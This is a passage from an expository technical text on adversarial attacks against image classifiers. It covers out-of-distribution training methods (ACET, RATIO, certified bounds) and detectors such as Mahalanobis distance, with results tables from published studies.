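Each step of a label-keeping attack makes the original label more probable. Against a robust network, these steps tend to add visible features of the class, such as a cat's pointed ears. The attacker's images may therefore be easier to recognise than those made against an undefended network, just as metamers of adversarially trained networks are easier to recognise than those of undefended ones.

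However, a robust network is also less sensitive to off-manifold changes, which are the changes that a label-keeping attacker needs. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when a linear classifier is trained with a penalty on its weights, those weights are a linear combination of the training images. An attacker can then add any pattern orthogonal to all of the training images, however large, without changing the score. Deep networks aren't linear, and the measurements cover small perturbations. Still, these results suggest that an attacker could draw faint features that the network detects and cover them with noise that it barely responds to.

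Nobody has measured which effect is stronger at an L2 distance of 16. Metamers don't show this, because the search for a metamer stops at the first image that matches, whereas an attacker can discard recognisable images and try again, or add a term to the objective that penalises recognisable images. Researchers could test this directly by showing people images made against both kinds of network at equal distances, along with noise of the same size.

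### Attacks that start from unrelated images

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on images that belong to none of its classes. For each image, they chose a target class, either at random or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. They then used PGD to perturb the image by up to 8/255 to make the network assign it that class.

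| Starting images | Success, random class | Success, least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |

The attack succeeded nearly four times as often when it started from noise as when it started from CIFAR-10 images. On the noise images where the attack succeeded, the network's average confidence in the chosen class was 86%.

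The random class was drawn from nine, so about a ninth of the time it was also the least likely class. Excluding those cases, the attack from noise succeeded about 98% of the time. The least likely class is harder to reach, but this doesn't really stop a label-keeping attacker, who can start from a different noise image or change the image by more than 8/255.

These results are consistent with the adversarial training objective, which only protects against changes close to the training images. Sehwag and colleagues therefore added a "background" class and trained the network to put attacked versions of unrelated images in it. Using just 5,000 ImageNet pictures for this training reduced the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on one collection of unrelated images also gave some protection against attacks that started from other collections.

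### Training for low confidence

A network can also signal that an image fits none of its classes by giving them all similar probabilities. A user can then reject any image whose top probability falls below a threshold. Hein and colleagues proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) in 2019, which trains networks to do this even under attack. As Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, formulate it, ACET minimises

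$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o} H(u+\delta)\Big], \qquad H(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x).$$

Here $u$ is an unrelated image, $\epsilon_o$ is the budget around it, and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ out of $K$. With ten classes, $H$ is lowest, at 2.30, when every class has a probability of 10%. If one class has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally, $H$ is 6.12. The inner attack searches for the perturbation that makes the network most confident, and training then lowers that confidence.

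ACET uses ordinary training on the labelled images. Augustin and colleagues replaced that part with adversarial training and called the combination RATIO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i} J(x+\delta,y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o} H(u+\delta)\Big].$$

For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from a collection of 80 million tiny photographs, with $\epsilon_o = 1$. The table gives results for L2 perturbations. Separation is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random unrelated one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Attacked separation is the same measure after an attacker raises the confidence in each unrelated image using an L2 budget of 1.

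| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Separation | Attacked separation | Average confidence in unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% | 62.0% |
| Low confidence, no attack | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% | 31.9% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon_i = 0.5$ | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
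| RATIO, $\epsilon_i = 0.25$ | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% | 33.9% |

Adversarial training alone leaves the network overconfident on unrelated images. RATIO removes much of this overconfidence without losing robust accuracy, and raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points. ACET reaches 52.3% robust accuracy without training on attacked CIFAR-10 images, though its results come from a smaller network because training the larger one failed. Augustin and colleagues think that training on attacked unrelated images makes the network ignore misleading features everywhere.

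RATIO works less well with more classes. On CIFAR-100, its separation under attack was only 54.5%, but this was still higher than the 24.8% for adversarial training at the same budget.

When Augustin and colleagues gradually raised RATIO's confidence in a class, high confidence typically appeared only after visible features of that class. If this also holds for images far from any photograph, an attacker who wants to keep the original label would have to leave something recognisable in the image or accept low confidence. Borji didn't test a network trained with RATIO. RATIO's training images are photographs, and an L2 budget of 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by less than five levels, so RATIO doesn't train directly on anything like the images that dissolve into coloured noise.

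### Certified low confidence

The attack used in ACET and RATIO can miss the perturbation that gives the highest confidence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead compute an upper bound on the confidence using interval bound propagation, which carries a range for each number through the network.

Suppose an image has pixel values (0.6, 0.4) and each may change by up to 0.1. The first value then lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. A neuron with weights (2, −1) gives at most 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 and at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each later layer computes its ranges from those of the layer before, up to the class scores. The final ranges may be wider than necessary, but they always contain every score that the allowed changes can produce.

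Let $m$ be the resulting upper bound on the difference between any two class scores. With ten classes, no probability can exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-m}},$$

which is 10% for $m = 0$ and about 23% for $m = 1$. Training minimises the ordinary loss on labelled images plus $\kappa$ times the average of $\ln(m^2/2 + 1)$ over unrelated ones. The logarithm keeps the second term manageable early in training, when $m$ is very large. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the trained CIFAR-10 network's confidence in any class is provably below 22.7% for all perturbations up to an L-infinity distance of 0.01.

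The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 at that distance. The guaranteed columns give the separation that remains even if every unrelated image gets the highest confidence its bound allows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, guaranteed | Uniform noise, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% | 0% |
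| Certified, 80% of unrelated images | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 95.3% |
| Certified, all unrelated images | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 99.0% |

In the third row, the bound applies only to the easiest 80% of unrelated images in each batch. Some of the supposedly unrelated photographs show CIFAR-10 classes, and requiring low confidence around all of them also lowers confidence in real CIFAR-10 images. This is why unaltered images are poorly separated in the last row.

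Training for these guarantees reduces clean accuracy very little, whereas training for certified robustness on the labelled images usually reduces it a lot. The guarantees are strong for uniform noise, even though the unrelated training images were photographs, but weak for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. ACET does better on CIFAR-100 under actual attacks.

Each guarantee for noise covers only a small box around one tested image. A label-keeping attacker can search outside these boxes, anywhere beyond the minimum distance, for an image that the network labels confidently, so strong results on noise do not establish that the network resists such attacks.

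### Detectors

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and add a separate detector. In Borji's tests, confidence and energy scores missed every dissolved image, while the Mahalanobis detector caught them all until the attacker accounted for it.

The energy score is computed from the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, so raising the original label's score can defeat an energy threshold just as it defeats a confidence threshold. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar weakness in ODIN, a detector based on adjusted confidence. ODIN caught at least 78% of unaltered images from each unrelated collection but missed 81.6% of internet photographs attacked at 8/255.

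The Mahalanobis detector uses the features $z$ that the network computes just before its class scores. With $\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the training features around these averages, the distance is given by

$$d_M^2 = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose a class has average features of (100, 0), and the second feature is independent of the first and has a standard deviation of 0.1. An image with features (100, 1) is ten standard deviations from the average, although the angle between the two feature vectors is only about half a degree. This may be why a detector based on angles to the nearest training images flagged none of Borji's images.

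Borji also tested whether a detector the attacker hadn't planned for would still work. Every image in the table kept its original label at an L2 distance of about 12.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Attacker evades the last-layer detector | Attacker evades detectors at both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, shared covariance | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Last layer, separate covariance per class | 95% | 0% | 0% |
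| Earlier layer | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Angle to nearest training images | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detector with separate covariances failed against the adaptive attack, like the others, when its threshold was set on images not used to fit it. Borji had first set the threshold on the same images used for fitting. With that threshold, the detector seemed to withstand the attack, but it also wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images.

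Metamers suggest why detectors of this kind are hard to secure. If an image exactly matches a photograph's activations at some layer, any detector that reads only that layer gives both the same score. Late-stage metamers of ordinary networks come close to such a match, and people mostly can't recognise them. The Mahalanobis distance may magnify the small mismatches that remain, but an attacker only has to get the score below the detector's threshold. Early-stage metamers still look like the photograph, so a detector that reads early layers might be harder to fool with an unrecognisable image. Both layers in Borji's test come from the later part of the network.

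The detector's initial success also depends on the architecture. On a small vision transformer, it flagged only 1% of label-keeping images at an L2 distance of 1 and 50% at 16, before the attacker tried to evade it.

The adaptive attack pulls an image's features back towards those of real photographs of its class, which could make the object easier to see again. Borji's participants judged only images from the ordinary attack. If people could recognise the images that evade the detector, then evading it would have required the attacker to give up making the object unrecognisable.
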